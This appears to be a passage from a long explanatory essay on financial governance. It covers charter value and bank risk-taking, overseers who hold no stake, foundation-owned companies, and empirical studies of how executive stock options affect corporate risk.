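The simple example assumes that the bank closes as soon as the gamble ends. A real bank expects to keep earning profits, which it would lose if it failed. The value of those future profits is called charter value or franchise value. It comes partly from limits on competition and partly from the bank's knowledge of its borrowers, which is hard to sell to anyone else.

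Let C be the value of the future business, which the owners keep only if the bank survives. They now receive 12 + C from the safe plan. The gamble gives them 30 + C or nothing, an average of 15 + C/2. The safe plan is better for them whenever C is above $6 billion, even if insurance covers every deposit.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why fixed-rate deposit insurance, which had rewarded gambling since the 1930s, caused serious trouble only from the early 1980s. Keeley attributed the change to competition. Rules that limited new banks and capped the interest paid on deposits had kept charters valuable. As rivals such as money market funds drew customers away and regulators relaxed the rules, charters lost value and banks had less reason to protect them. Among 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, those with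 less valuable charters held less capital and faced a higher risk of default.

The savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, were an extreme case. Competition had already reduced the profits they could expect when rising interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s destroyed much of their capital. Many used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property, and taxpayers eventually had to rescue their insurance fund.

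In 1995, Gary Gorton and Richard Rosen offered a different explanation for risk-taking by banks in the 1980s. They argued that bad managers in a declining industry take large risks to look like good ones and keep their jobs. In their account, shareholders would have preferred safer assets but could not easily remove the managers. They found that risk rose and then fell as insiders owned more of a bank, a pattern they thought fitted entrenched managers better than risk-shifting by owners. If they are right, more ownership by executives could reduce risk once the stake is large enough.

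Charter value also appears to matter less when capital is plentiful. Furlong and Kwan followed 626 bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003. Banks with more valuable charters took less risk in the earlier years, when charter values were low on average. The link weakened later, although charters had become more valuable. Furlong and Kwan attribute this partly to the capital that banks had built up since the early 1990s, since owners with more of their own money at stake have less to gain from gambling. Their sample excluded insolvent banks and those close to failure, where the temptation to gamble should be greatest.

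### Executives' jobs and reputations

When a bank fails, its executives lose their shares, their salaries, their standing and the value of skills that may be useful only in that bank. A manager with few shares may therefore refuse a gamble that shareholders want.

Suppose failure would cost the chief executive of the $102 billion bank $10 million in future earnings. The gamble fails half the time, so the average cost is $5 million. An executive who owns 0.1% of the shares would receive only $3 million of the owners' $3 billion gain and would do better to refuse. One who owns 0.34%, the median for S&P 500 chief executives in 2014, would receive $10.2 million and would do better to take the gamble.

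That comparison considers only averages. The executive with 0.34% would have about $41 million for certain under the safe plan, and an even chance of $102 million or nothing under the gamble. Many people would take the $41 million. A larger shareholding therefore increases an executive's average gain from the gamble, but also makes the gamble more frightening.

*Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Rebecca Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) examined insiders' shareholdings and charter value together, using 367 bank holding companies from 1991 to 1995. It measured risk by the volatility of each company's share price. Companies whose officers and directors held some shares were about 9% riskier than those whose officers and directors held none. The difference was about 20% among the half of companies with less valuable charters, while the other half showed no significant relation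 between insiders' shareholdings and risk.

One would expect this if equity leads insiders to do what shareholders want. When the future business is valuable, shareholders and managers both want to protect it, so it matters little whose wishes prevail. When that business is worth little, shareholders want to gamble and managers without shares hold back. In a related international study reported by VoxEU, Luc Laeven and Ross Levine found that deposit insurance was associated with more risk only at banks with a powerful large owner.

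But in the US data, once insiders held any shares, the size of their stake made little difference to risk, except that risk fell at low-charter companies where insiders held over 40%. Most of those companies were small, and their insiders probably had much of their wealth in them. The main result also rests on few cases, because companies with low charter value and no insider shareholdings made up only about 4% of the sample. Most of these acquired insider shareholders within a year, and risk rose when they did. Demsetz and colleagues suggest that insider shareholding may be a sign that a company rewards managers for performance in several ways, so shares alone may not explain the difference in risk. They also acknowledge that a company's choice of risk may influence who owns it, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

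### Thin capital and short horizons

The case for caution weakens as a bank approaches failure. A charter that the bank will probably lose anyway is worth little to its owners, and an executive who expects to be out of work soon has less of a career to protect. Bebchuk and Spamann cut the assets of their $100 bank to $85, $5 less than it owes depositors. Shareholders gain nothing from a plan that adds $5 for certain, because the money goes to depositors. They would do better with a plan that has a one-in-ten chance of adding $15, even though it adds only $1.50 on average, because it could leave them with something.

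Thin capital can also lead owners to refuse a safety measure. If the bank in the first example has already taken the gamble, raising $10 billion of new capital would leave it with either $130 billion or $90 billion in assets. The shares would then be worth $40 billion or nothing, an average of $20 billion, which is only $5 billion more than before. The other $5 billion protects the lenders or their insurer. Because shareholders would pay $10 billion to gain $5 billion, a board acting for them has a reason to delay raising capital when the bank most needs it.

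Bhagat and Bolton (2011), whose other work links directors' shareholdings to higher profits, accept part of this argument. They favour paying bank executives in equity that they must keep for two to four years after leaving office. They add that such pay stops motivating managers as a bank's equity approaches zero, so banks need considerably more capital.

Long holding periods address a different weakness, that a dangerous strategy may look excellent for years. Bebchuk and Spamann compare two strategies for a bank with $10 of capital. The first has a 90% chance of gaining $2 and a 10% chance of losing $10, and the second has a 90% chance of gaining $3 and a 10% chance of losing $50. Shareholders lose $10 if either fails, so they prefer the second, although it loses $2.30 on average counting everyone's losses. If the same odds applied every year, an executive who could sell after two years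 would have an 81% chance of leaving before the loss arrived, compared with 35% for one who had to wait ten years.

Bebchuk would let executives sell their shares on a fixed schedule, with a fifth of each year's shares released in each of the five years after they vest. He warned that tying sales to retirement would give the most successful executives a reason to quit so that they could cash in. Under either rule, executives are more likely to still own shares when a hidden risk comes to light, but once the shares are worthless, a $50 loss costs them no more than a $10 loss.

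## The view that overseers should hold no stake

Long holding periods and pay tied to bonds as well as shares are meant to improve an overseer's financial interest in the company. Another approach is to remove that interest. If someone's job is to protect depositors, patients or the public from a company's mistakes, their wealth should not depend on its share price.

Suppose a company can launch a product now or first spend a year on safety work that would make it harmless. The delay would cost shareholders $1 billion. Launching now carries a 10% chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $4 billion and outsiders would bear the rest. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the delay is worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted. Shareholders' expected loss from an accident is only $400 million, so they would rather launch now. An overseer who owned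 0.01% of the company would therefore be $60,000 worse off on average by voting for delay, while an overseer with no shares would lose nothing.

Many people would give up $60,000 to do the right thing, but it is harder to know what the right thing is when the 10% is only an estimate. If the chance of an accident were below 5%, launching now would be better for everyone. An honest overseer with shares could therefore favor launching just by finding the optimistic engineers a little more convincing than the pessimistic ones. Nobody, including the overseer, could tell afterwards whether the shares had made the difference. Declaring the shareholding would not solve this, so supporters of the view want overseers to have no stake at all.

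Older professions have rules of this kind. US federal judges must withdraw from a case if they own any shares in one of the parties. Trust law generally forbids trustees from profiting from the property they manage, apart from an agreed fee. Auditors may not own shares in the companies whose accounts they check. These rules apply to honest people too, because outsiders cannot tell which judgements a financial interest has affected.

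Directors are only partly comparable to judges. A judge must be neutral between the parties, but a director of an ordinary Delaware company owes loyalty to the company and its stockholders, and a stake may suit that duty well. The case for disinterested overseers is strongest where the overseer must also protect someone other than the company and its stockholders. It also applies to some tasks on which stockholders' own interests conflict, such as checking the accounts.

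### Audit committees paid in shares

Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the audit committee of a US listed company has appointed, paid and overseen its outside auditor. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?*, point out that it is inconsistent to bar auditors from owning a client's shares, on grounds of independence, while considering share ownership good practice for the committee members who supervise them.

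They tested the effect of such pay in experimental markets, where participants acted as committee members. Some received pay with no link to investors' wealth, while others received a bonus tied to the wealth of either current or future shareholders. These shareholders' interests conflict because people who are about to sell gain from a flattering report, while the people who buy from them gain from a gloomy one.

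Members without a stock-like bonus were the most objective. Those paid like current shareholders favoured current shareholders at the expense of future ones, and those paid like future shareholders did the opposite. A member who can sell shares today has interests like a current shareholder's, while one with restricted shares has interests more like a future shareholder's. On this evidence, proposals to make directors hold their shares for longer would bias them towards future shareholders instead of making them objective.

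The experimenters decided who received which bonus, so the selection problem does not arise. But the experiment measured how fairly people report, so it provides little evidence on whether a committee member with no shares would work as hard to discover what managers had hidden.

Studies of real companies can capture both effects, though less cleanly. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that restated (corrected) their published accounts because of error or fraud with 153 similar companies that did not. They found that both short-term and long-term option grants to audit committee members were associated with more restatements, though they had expected long-term grants to be associated with fewer.

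This fits the experiment, but there are other explanations. Companies that pay committee members in options may be younger or growing faster, and matching may not remove every such difference. A restatement also requires someone to find the error, so a more diligent committee could produce more restatements.

Later research is divided. Jain, Adegbite and Nguyen (2026), in *'No' to stock-based compensation for directors*, compared 354 US companies facing lawsuits over misleading financial information with 354 matched companies. Shares and options made up 50% of directors' pay at the sued companies and 46% at the matched ones. After controlling for other differences, the link between equity pay and fraud was weak and came from the executives on the board. For independent directors, neither the share of pay in equity nor the size of their holdings was significantly linked to fraud. The evidence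 therefore does not support a recommendation as strong as the paper's title for the independent directors who sit on audit committees.

In *Audit Committee Equity Incentives and Stock Price Crash Risk*, Shen, Li and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Archambeault and colleagues. The paper covers US companies from 2001 to 2018 and measures how prone each share price was to sudden collapse, which often happens when bad news that managers have withheld comes out. Crash risk was 14–15% lower when the equity share of committee members' pay was one standard deviation higher. The link was stronger where the committee had more financial expertise, as one would expect if equity led capable members to monitor more closely.

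They also compared companies that sharply increased the equity share of committee pay with similar companies that did not. Crash risk followed the same trend in both groups before the change, then fell in the first group in the second and third years afterwards. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but the companies chose to change the pay and may have improved their oversight in other ways at the same time.

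Most of the benefit that Shen and colleagues found came from options, while Archambeault and colleagues linked options to more restatements. These results are hard to reconcile, and more recent studies don't settle the matter. *Paying for integrity* (2025) links more cash in committee pay to better earnings quality at US companies. Bhuiyan, Opare and Ahmed (2024), in *Does Audit Committee Busyness Affect Financial Restatement?*, conclude from Australian data that shareholders can benefit when committee members own shares. The experiment is good evidence that a stake can bias a checker's judgement, but the company data do not show that this bias usually outweighs any extra effort the stake encourages.

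### Savings institutions without shareholders

Audit committee members without shares still work for a company that has shareholders. A mutual savings institution has no shareholders because its depositors own it. If the lenders in the earlier bank example had also owned the bank, they would have had no reason to want the gamble, because they would have borne its whole $2 billion loss.

Deposit insurance weakens this logic, since the insurer would pay for a failure. But in practice a mutual is usually run by its managers rather than its depositors. The managers cannot own shares in it, so they would gain little from a successful gamble and could lose their jobs after a failed one. Simons (1992), in a review of converted savings institutions in New England, describes Ronald Masulis's suggestion that such managers will choose safer, less profitable projects. On that account, converting a mutual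 into a company with shareholders should make it more efficient and riskier.

In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, Esty (1997) found that savings and loans with shareholders had more variable profits than mutuals from 1982 to 1988. Mutuals that converted to share ownership then invested more in risky assets, and their profits became more variable.

Esty's *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997) also followed two institutions from 1983 to 1988 that had previously been similar. One stayed mutual, while the other converted to share ownership and only then adopted a riskier financial strategy. The strategy eventually ruined the converted institution, but its controlling shareholders still received large payments from it. This is close to a textbook case of risk-shifting, but two institutions are too few to show how common it was.

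The same contrast appeared in the 2008 crisis. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, covers savings institutions about the size of a community bank. Between 2007 and 2013, mutuals failed at a much lower rate than institutions with shareholders. The difference remained after controlling for local economic shocks and other characteristics of the institutions. The only loan concentration that predicted failure was in construction and land development.

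These results agree with the New York comparison described earlier and share its main weakness, which is that mutuals choose whether to convert. Conversion also changes access to capital as well as incentives. A mutual cannot sell shares, so it has to grow slowly out of its profits. A newly converted institution has fresh capital and may move into unfamiliar lending for that reason alone. Some comparisons of institutions before and after conversion have found no significant change in strategy.

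On balance, the evidence suggests that savings institutions without shareholders take less risk. It is less informative about overseers, because conversion to stock ownership gives shares to investors and often to managers and directors too. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the overseers' own stakes from the effect of having shareholders to please.

### Companies controlled by foundations

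Foundation-owned companies are a closer comparison, because they are ordinary businesses, some with outside shareholders, controlled by people who own no shares. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a company, usually donated by the founder late in life. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation resemble industrial foundations in some ways. A foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882, and foundations also control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, report that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies.

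The people who run these foundations have almost none of the usual incentives. Their pay is fixed and averages just over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed Danish companies earn, and one in ten is unpaid. They get no shares or options in the company and seldom, if ever, own any. Most boards choose their own new members. No bidder can take over the company without the foundation's consent, and shareholders cannot vote out the foundation's directors. If directors needed a stake to monitor well, these companies should do badly.

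Companies owned by foundations generally don't perform worse than other companies. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that, among Denmark's 300 largest companies, those owned by foundations did slightly better than the rest between 1982 and 1992. Hansmann and Thomsen report that later Danish studies found them similarly profitable to other companies, with steadier earnings. But *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* finds that such companies are financed more conservatively than matching family firms and perform somewhat worse financially.

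The averages may also overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the comparison, while foundations usually refuse to sell. Companies that cannot easily raise money may invest only in their best projects, which raises their average return but not necessarily their total profit. Hansmann and Thomsen also cite research in which large foundation-owned companies were more profitable than their rivals and small ones were less profitable.

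A newer, international study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), compared listed companies under foundation control with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher returns on assets and a higher Tobin's Q. Investors also reacted better to their acquisition announcements, although one might fear empire-building from managers whose owners have no personal stake. The main sample had only 97 foundation-owned companies, and Schröder and Thomsen do not claim that foundation ownership caused the better results. Several foundations that control companies, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, helped fund the research.

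Profitability does not show how much risk a company takes. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared debt and survival at 394 foundation-owned Danish companies and about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012, excluding financial companies. Equity financed 52% of assets at the foundation-owned companies and 42% at the others. The gap was 11 percentage points after adjusting for size, profitability and industry, and 6 points when the comparison was with family firms. More equity weakens the incentive to shift risk onto creditors, as it does at banks.

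Thomsen and colleagues also estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10% for others. Part of that difference arises because founders typically set up a foundation when the company is already about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. But even among companies that reached the age of 30, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had not survived to 60, compared with 80% of the others.

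In this study, a company survives only if it stays both solvent and independent. A company bought at a good price therefore counts as not surviving, and a foundation can prevent that outcome by refusing every offer. Foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or change hands. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that founders may also choose a foundation because their company is already run for the long term.

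### Distance from management

Comparing foundations with one another avoids some of these problems. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish foundations and their companies between 2003 and 2008, and gave each one a score for how far its structure put the foundation's board in the position of an outside owner. A foundation gained a point for each of these features:

- no more than two of its board members also sit on the company's board
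- its office is at a different address from the company's
- it owns more than one company
- its charter includes a general charitable purpose
- the company has other shareholders, whether private or on the stock exchange

Companies whose foundations scored higher earned a higher return on assets, and Hansmann and Thomsen describe the relationship as strong and robust. They offer two explanations. A board separate from the managers may be harder for them to win over and less prone to the overconfidence and groupthink of people who run a business together every day. Alternatively, the separation may help board members see themselves as the founder's successors, with a duty to keep the company successful. Hansmann and Thomsen cannot clearly distinguish between the two with their data, but they think only the second can explain why these companies do so well.

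If they are right, independence from management matters even among overseers who own no shares. A trustee who shares an office and most of a board with the executives may have no financial stake and still see things as they do. But the score also rises when the company has outside shareholders, who may complain about poor results, and a stock market listing gives the board a public measure of performance. So the study does not show that overseers do best when they are furthest from shareholders. It measures success by profit, as the studies of director ownership do.

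The foundations also have an interest in profit. Their members own none of the company, but the foundation does, and it may depend on the company's dividends for the grants it makes. Hansmann and Thomsen therefore expected a charitable purpose to make a board keener on profit. Someone who wouldn't compromise their judgement to enrich themselves might do so to fund medical research.

Danish banks provide the most worrying evidence. A 1988 law allowed cooperative savings institutions to become listed companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and Hansmann and Thomsen report that critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for monitoring them badly. These directors held no shares, yet they did not stop the risk-taking. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the directors also had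 no famous founder whose work they felt bound to preserve. That may be true, but it is an explanation after the event. A simpler explanation is that banks offer more opportunities for risk-shifting than breweries do, and other shareholders still want to take them even when the overseers hold no stake.

### Effort, information and accountability

The main objection to disinterested oversight, which the Danish banks illustrate, is that overseers with no stake have no financial reason to be diligent. In the product-launch example, an overseer without shares neither loses nor gains money by voting for delay, so they would be no worse off financially if they never read the safety report.

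One answer is that a fixed fee can pay overseers for their time without influencing their conclusions. Hansmann and Thomsen draw on Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's theory of jobs in which only some of the work is easy to measure. If pay rewards the measurable part, people neglect the rest, so a flat wage may work better. An overseer's job fits this description because the share price is visible every day but prevented accidents are not. But the theory assumes that people already want to do the job reasonably well, so it matters a great deal who chooses the overseers and what they look for.

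There is some evidence that overseers without a stake do act when a company performs badly. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers of foundation-owned companies generally left less often than managers of other companies. After a year of losses, however, departures rose by about 0.11 per company, compared with 0.03 elsewhere. This suggests that the boards were still paying attention, although the data do not show who resigned and who was dismissed, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant among larger companies.

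A fixed fee can still discourage an overseer from challenging the chief executive, as in the earlier example of the director with $900,000 in future fees to lose. A single short term, with no reappointment and no early removal except for misconduct, would eliminate that risk, but overseers would leave just as they came to understand the business. The Danish evidence does not support short terms, since foundation directors serve longer than directors of other companies.

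Concern for reputation may also motivate overseers, but not dependably. Jain and colleagues review studies of directors whose companies were accused of fraud. Some studies found that these directors lost seats on other boards, and others found no penalty. The average foundation director in Denmark is 64 and probably has little career left to protect. Reputation also depends on publicity, so it gives an overseer little reason to stop a danger that may not become public for ten years.

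Critics also object that people outside the company will know too little about it. Owning shares would not solve this, because shares give a director a reason to ask questions but no better access to the answers. That access comes from a right to see documents and question staff, and from advisers the executives did not appoint. Some contact with the company's board also helps. Hansmann and Thomsen accept that a small overlap between a foundation's board and its company's board may keep the foundation informed, and they allow two shared members in their score.

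The remaining objection is that overseers with no stake may answer to nobody. Shareholders can vote out ordinary directors, while most foundation boards choose their own successors. An outside body can appoint them instead, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does for the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several countries, finds foundation ownership financially sustainable but warns that it needs a climate of good governance, which cannot be taken for granted.

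A legal duty is a further safeguard if someone can enforce it. In the United States, a state attorney general usually does so when the overseers control a charity. In Denmark, a regulator checks whether foundations follow the law and their charters, and foundations must publish audited accounts that disclose any deals in which board members have a conflict of interest. But the regulator cannot intervene in business decisions, and it can replace board members only for gross violations, which do not include poor management. Private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement.

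What the duty requires matters as much as how it is enforced. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen quote as typical, makes continuing and developing its companies the first purpose and charity the second. Under those terms, a board that shut down a profitable but dangerous business would have trouble defending the decision, even if none of its members owned shares.

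## Whether shares and options make managers bolder or more cautious

Foundation directors are unusual in having no personal stake in the share price. Most people who run large companies hold shares, options or both, and economists disagree about whether these holdings make them bolder or more cautious. Most of the research here covers ordinary companies that are not close to failure, rather than banks, which have special incentives.

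### Too much wealth in one company

Executives usually have much more of their income and wealth tied to one company than its investors do. In 1981 Yakov Amihud and Baruch Lev used this difference to explain why companies buy businesses unrelated to their own. Such mergers do little for shareholders, who can spread their risks more cheaply by buying shares in both companies. But they steady the combined company's profits, which makes its executives' jobs and wealth safer. Amihud and Lev saw this safety as a perk that managers buy with shareholders' money. They found that companies controlled by their managers made more of these purchases than companies with a powerful shareholder.

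An executive with a larger shareholding bears more of the cost of a wasteful merger, but also has more wealth to protect. If a merger lowers the share price by 1%, an executive with $20 million in shares loses $200,000. The executive may consider that a reasonable price for insurance against losing most of the $20 million.

Clifford Smith and René Stulz made a related argument in 1985 about hedging, which means using contracts to protect a company against changes in prices, interest rates or exchange rates. For example, an oil producer can agree today on a price for next year's oil. Smith and Stulz predicted that a risk-averse manager with a large shareholding would want to hedge, because swings in the company's value also affect the manager's own wealth. Options weaken this motive, since a hedge that removes the swings also removes the chance of a very large payoff. A board whose executives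 take less risk than shareholders want can therefore try to make them bolder by giving them options.

### When options make their holder cautious

This remedy may fail because a risk-averse person cares about more than the average payoff. For example, an executive with $1 million in savings might judge gains and losses in proportion to their wealth, so that doubling it would please them as much as halving it would hurt. The company's shares trade at $50 and will end at $60 or $40 under a calm strategy, or at $80 or $20 under a volatile one, with equal chances in each case. The executive has options to buy shares at $35.

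| Executive's holding | Final wealth, calm strategy | Final wealth, volatile strategy | Preferred strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 shares | $7 million or $5 million | $9 million or $3 million | Calm |
| 50,000 options | $2.25 million or $1.25 million | $3.25 million or $1 million | Volatile |
| 500,000 options | $13.5 million or $3.5 million | $23.5 million or $1 million | Calm |

Each option pays $15 on average under the calm strategy and $22.50 under the volatile one. By choosing the volatile strategy, an executive with 50,000 options would lose $250,000 in the bad outcome but gain an extra $1 million in the good one. An executive with 500,000 options could lose $2.5 million out of $3.5 million in the bad outcome, and so prefers the calm strategy. In this example, the preference switches at 120,000 options.

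Jennifer Carpenter (2000) analysed how options affect a risk-averse manager who cannot sell or hedge them. She found that options encourage extreme gambles when they are nearly worthless, but that giving the manager more of them can reduce the risk the manager chooses. Stephen Ross (2004) named the two effects involved. The convexity effect works through vega and encourages risk-taking, while the magnification effect works through delta and discourages it in a cautious holder.

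### Correlations between vega and company policy

Most studies try to isolate the convexity effect by comparing executives with different vegas and adjusting for their deltas. Delta is usually larger than vega. Garfinkel, Kim and Lee (2013), in *The Interactive Influence of External and Internal Governance on Risk Taking*, report that US chief executives had an average delta of $635,000 and an average vega of $63,000 between 1993 and 2000. The average executive would therefore have gained about as much from a 1% rise in the share price as from a ten-percentage-point rise in volatility.

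Coles and colleagues found that chief executives with higher vegas ran companies that spent relatively more on research and less on plant and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more. Each of these choices can make results more volatile. Research may produce nothing, while a factory usually has some resale value. Borrowing makes the shares riskier even if the business does not change. If debt funds half of a company's assets, a 10% fall in the value of the assets cuts the share value by 20%.

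These estimates already allow for risky companies granting more options. But Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn point out in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* that the method assumes the riskiness of a company's business has no effect on the projects it chooses, which is doubtful. A hidden trait such as boldness may also explain part of the link between vega and risk, since Coles reports in *Managerial Attributes, Incentives, and Performance* that lasting differences between individual managers account for 73% of the explained variation in delta and 60% of that in vega.

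The effect of options also depends on the kind of risk. An executive who fears a general fall in the stock market can sell some of their other stocks, but can't easily protect themselves against a disaster at their own company. *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* (Armstrong and Vashishtha, 2012) found that vega led executives to take more market-wide risk but not more company-specific risk. If this is right, options may do little to encourage gambles that endanger only one company.

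Sanders and Hambrick, in *Swinging for the fences*, found that chief executives with many options invested heavily and produced extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that options can encourage managers to take bad risks as well as be bolder.

### The Delaware takeover rulings of 1995

The first natural experiment concerns the threat of a takeover. A hostile bidder can buy a badly run company and dismiss its executives, so managers who fear takeovers have a reason to pursue profitable risks they would otherwise avoid. In 1995 two court decisions strengthened Delaware companies' defences. One approved poison pills, which let existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a bidder acquires too many. The other supported their use alongside staggered boards, where only some directors face election each year, so a bidder cannot quickly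 replace them all.

Low (2009), in *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation*, used the rulings to study what managers did when this pressure eased. The paper compared Delaware companies with companies incorporated in other states, which the rulings did not directly affect. Risk at the Delaware companies fell by 6%, mostly where the chief executive had a low vega. A 2006 working-paper version reported a fall of 5% overall and more than 10% at companies whose chief executives had a low vega. Low also found that the reduction in risk destroyed value, which suggests that these managers were giving up good projects.

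The rulings gave all Delaware executives more freedom to avoid risk without directly changing their options. Executives with higher vega, meaning they had more to gain from volatility, used that freedom less. But they may have differed from low-vega executives in other ways, and boards soon responded to the rulings by increasing executives' incentives to take risk. Garfinkel and colleagues object that vega was therefore changing during the years when Low measured risk.

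The study repeated the comparison using the chief executive's age, which the court ruling could not affect. Older chief executives of Delaware companies reduced risk after 1995, while those aged 50 or under increased it. The difference between the two groups was larger where vega was low. Younger executives may have wanted to stand out to future employers, and those who took more risk were more likely to find another executive job if they left. Career ambitions can apparently encourage risk-taking even when stock options provide little incentive for it.

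### Chemicals newly listed as causes of cancer

Researchers had another opportunity to study this when the US government added chemicals to its official list of carcinogens. Companies whose workers had already handled a listed chemical suddenly faced possible lawsuits and expensive new rules. The potential liability was typically about 5% of a company's assets, enough to raise the median company's chance of financial distress thirtyfold.

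Gormley and colleagues compared 143 companies that faced this danger after listings in 1985, 1989, 1991, 2000 and 2004 with 341 companies in the same broad industries whose workers had no recorded exposure to the newly listed chemicals. Before the listings, the two groups were similar in size, profitability, riskiness and executive pay. Because the listings came as a surprise, the shares and options that executives already held could not have been a response to them.

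Executives had good reason to make their companies safer after a listing, but those with high vegas did less to reduce risk. The yearly variance of share returns, which is volatility squared, rose by about 0.10 at the average affected company, compared with a sample average of 0.23. Where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation above average, the variance rose by about 0.15. These chief executives built up less cash, made smaller cuts to research, and were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy a business in another industry. They also reduced borrowing by about one percentage point less, although that difference was no longer statistically significant after further adjustments.

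Delta had the opposite effect on financial policy. Executives whose wealth was more sensitive to the share price cut borrowing further and built up more cash. Many also reduced their personal exposure. In the year of a listing, chief executives of affected companies exercised about $2 million more in options than those at other companies.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between vega and risk, because the danger the companies faced changed for reasons outside their control. It still doesn't show what would have happened if a board had given the same executive more options. Bold executives may have had higher vegas to begin with and reacted less to the bad news. The result held when Gormley and colleagues adjusted for executives' age and length of service and for the company's financial strength, but they could not observe boldness directly.

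The workplace data also described industries rather than individual companies, so some companies in the affected group may never have used the chemical. That would probably make the estimated effects too small.

### When companies had to count options as an expense

The 2005 accounting change is a more direct test because it altered the options themselves. Until then, most companies reported the cost of an option as the current share price minus the price the executive would pay. Boards usually set the two prices equal, so the reported cost was zero even when the options were worth millions.

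Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, estimate that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points. Companies facing the largest new accounting charges cut options most. Companies replaced options with bonuses, restricted stock and other long-term awards, so vega (the sensitivity of executives' wealth to stock volatility) fell significantly, while delta (its sensitivity to the stock price) changed fairly little.

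If options had been encouraging risk, companies should have become more cautious after cutting back on them. Hayes and colleagues found little sign of this in investment, borrowing or overall risk. They concluded that boards had favoured options largely because options appeared to cost nothing. Companies with more research spending and better growth prospects, which supposedly needed options most, were not generally more reluctant to give them up.

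### Grants that rise on a timetable

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, found the opposite using multi-year pay plans. Some boards gave a chief executive options worth the same total each year for two or three years, then set a new and usually higher value. In 90% of cases, a plan lasted as long as the one before it, so Shue and Townsend could predict when the next increase was due, and the timing differed across companies. Executives due for a new plan received an increase in option grants about 15% larger than executives in other years did.

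Other boards fixed the number of options instead of their value, and Shue and Townsend used these plans for a separate test. In their illustration, both kinds of plan start with 28,128 options worth $1 million. If the share price rises by 20%, an executive on a fixed-number plan gets 28,128 options again, now worth $1.2 million, while one on a fixed-value plan gets 23,440, still worth $1 million. An industry-wide boom therefore gives the executive on the fixed-number plan a larger grant, even if neither executive did anything to cause it.

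Both tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised share-price volatility by 2.8–4.2%. At the median company, that is a rise from 29% to about 30%. Extra borrowing, rather than a change in the business itself, explained nearly half of the increase. The effects on investment were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Shue and Townsend found that volatility did not rise when a new plan was due but the executive's options did not increase, which makes it less likely that some other event in the company's calendar caused the effect. New plans also did not coincide with more product launches. The effect was three to five times larger where the new grant was large relative to the options the executive already held. It was also about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance.

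The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. In 2000 the median new grant under a fixed-value plan had a vega of about $14,000, meaning it gained about that much value for each one-point rise in volatility. With 10% more options, the executive would have gained only about $1,400 more. It seems unlikely that many chief executives would take on more debt for such a small sum. Shue and Townsend also acknowledge that volatility and borrowing at large companies stayed roughly stable while option pay soared, so something else must have been holding risk down.

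Gormley and colleagues also object that both tests depend on boards having chosen the type or length of a plan without regard to how it would affect risk. Shue and Townsend checked this where they could and found, for example, that the two groups of companies responded similarly to industry booms when executives were not on either kind of plan.

### Why the results seem to conflict

According to Hayes and colleagues, companies cut options sharply without becoming safer, while Shue and Townsend found that even a small increase in options made companies riskier. Shue and Townsend think the accounting change is a poor test of options because companies replaced them with other equity at the same time. By 2008, nearly 40% of equity awards included performance targets. A share that vests only if profits reach a target pays nothing below it, much like an option. Standard data lack the detail needed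 to calculate the vega of these awards, so executives' incentives to take risk may have fallen less than measured.

Timing is another difficulty. The rule had been under discussion for years, and more than a hundred companies had begun to report options as an expense by 2002. It also applied to new grants, while executives kept many of their old options, so a company could stop granting options and leave much of the incentive in place for some time. In the study of carcinogen listings, holdings from before the listing still accounted for almost half of executives' vega three years later.

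Later research on the same accounting change did find an effect. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, compared companies that had relied heavily on options with companies that had used few. They argue that share-price volatility is a poor measure of risk-taking because it depends partly on the market, and because researchers also use it to calculate vega, which can create an automatic link between the two. They instead measured the riskiness of each company's mix of businesses. By this measure, a company that sells a software division and expands in food, for example, becomes safer even if its share price swings widely that year.

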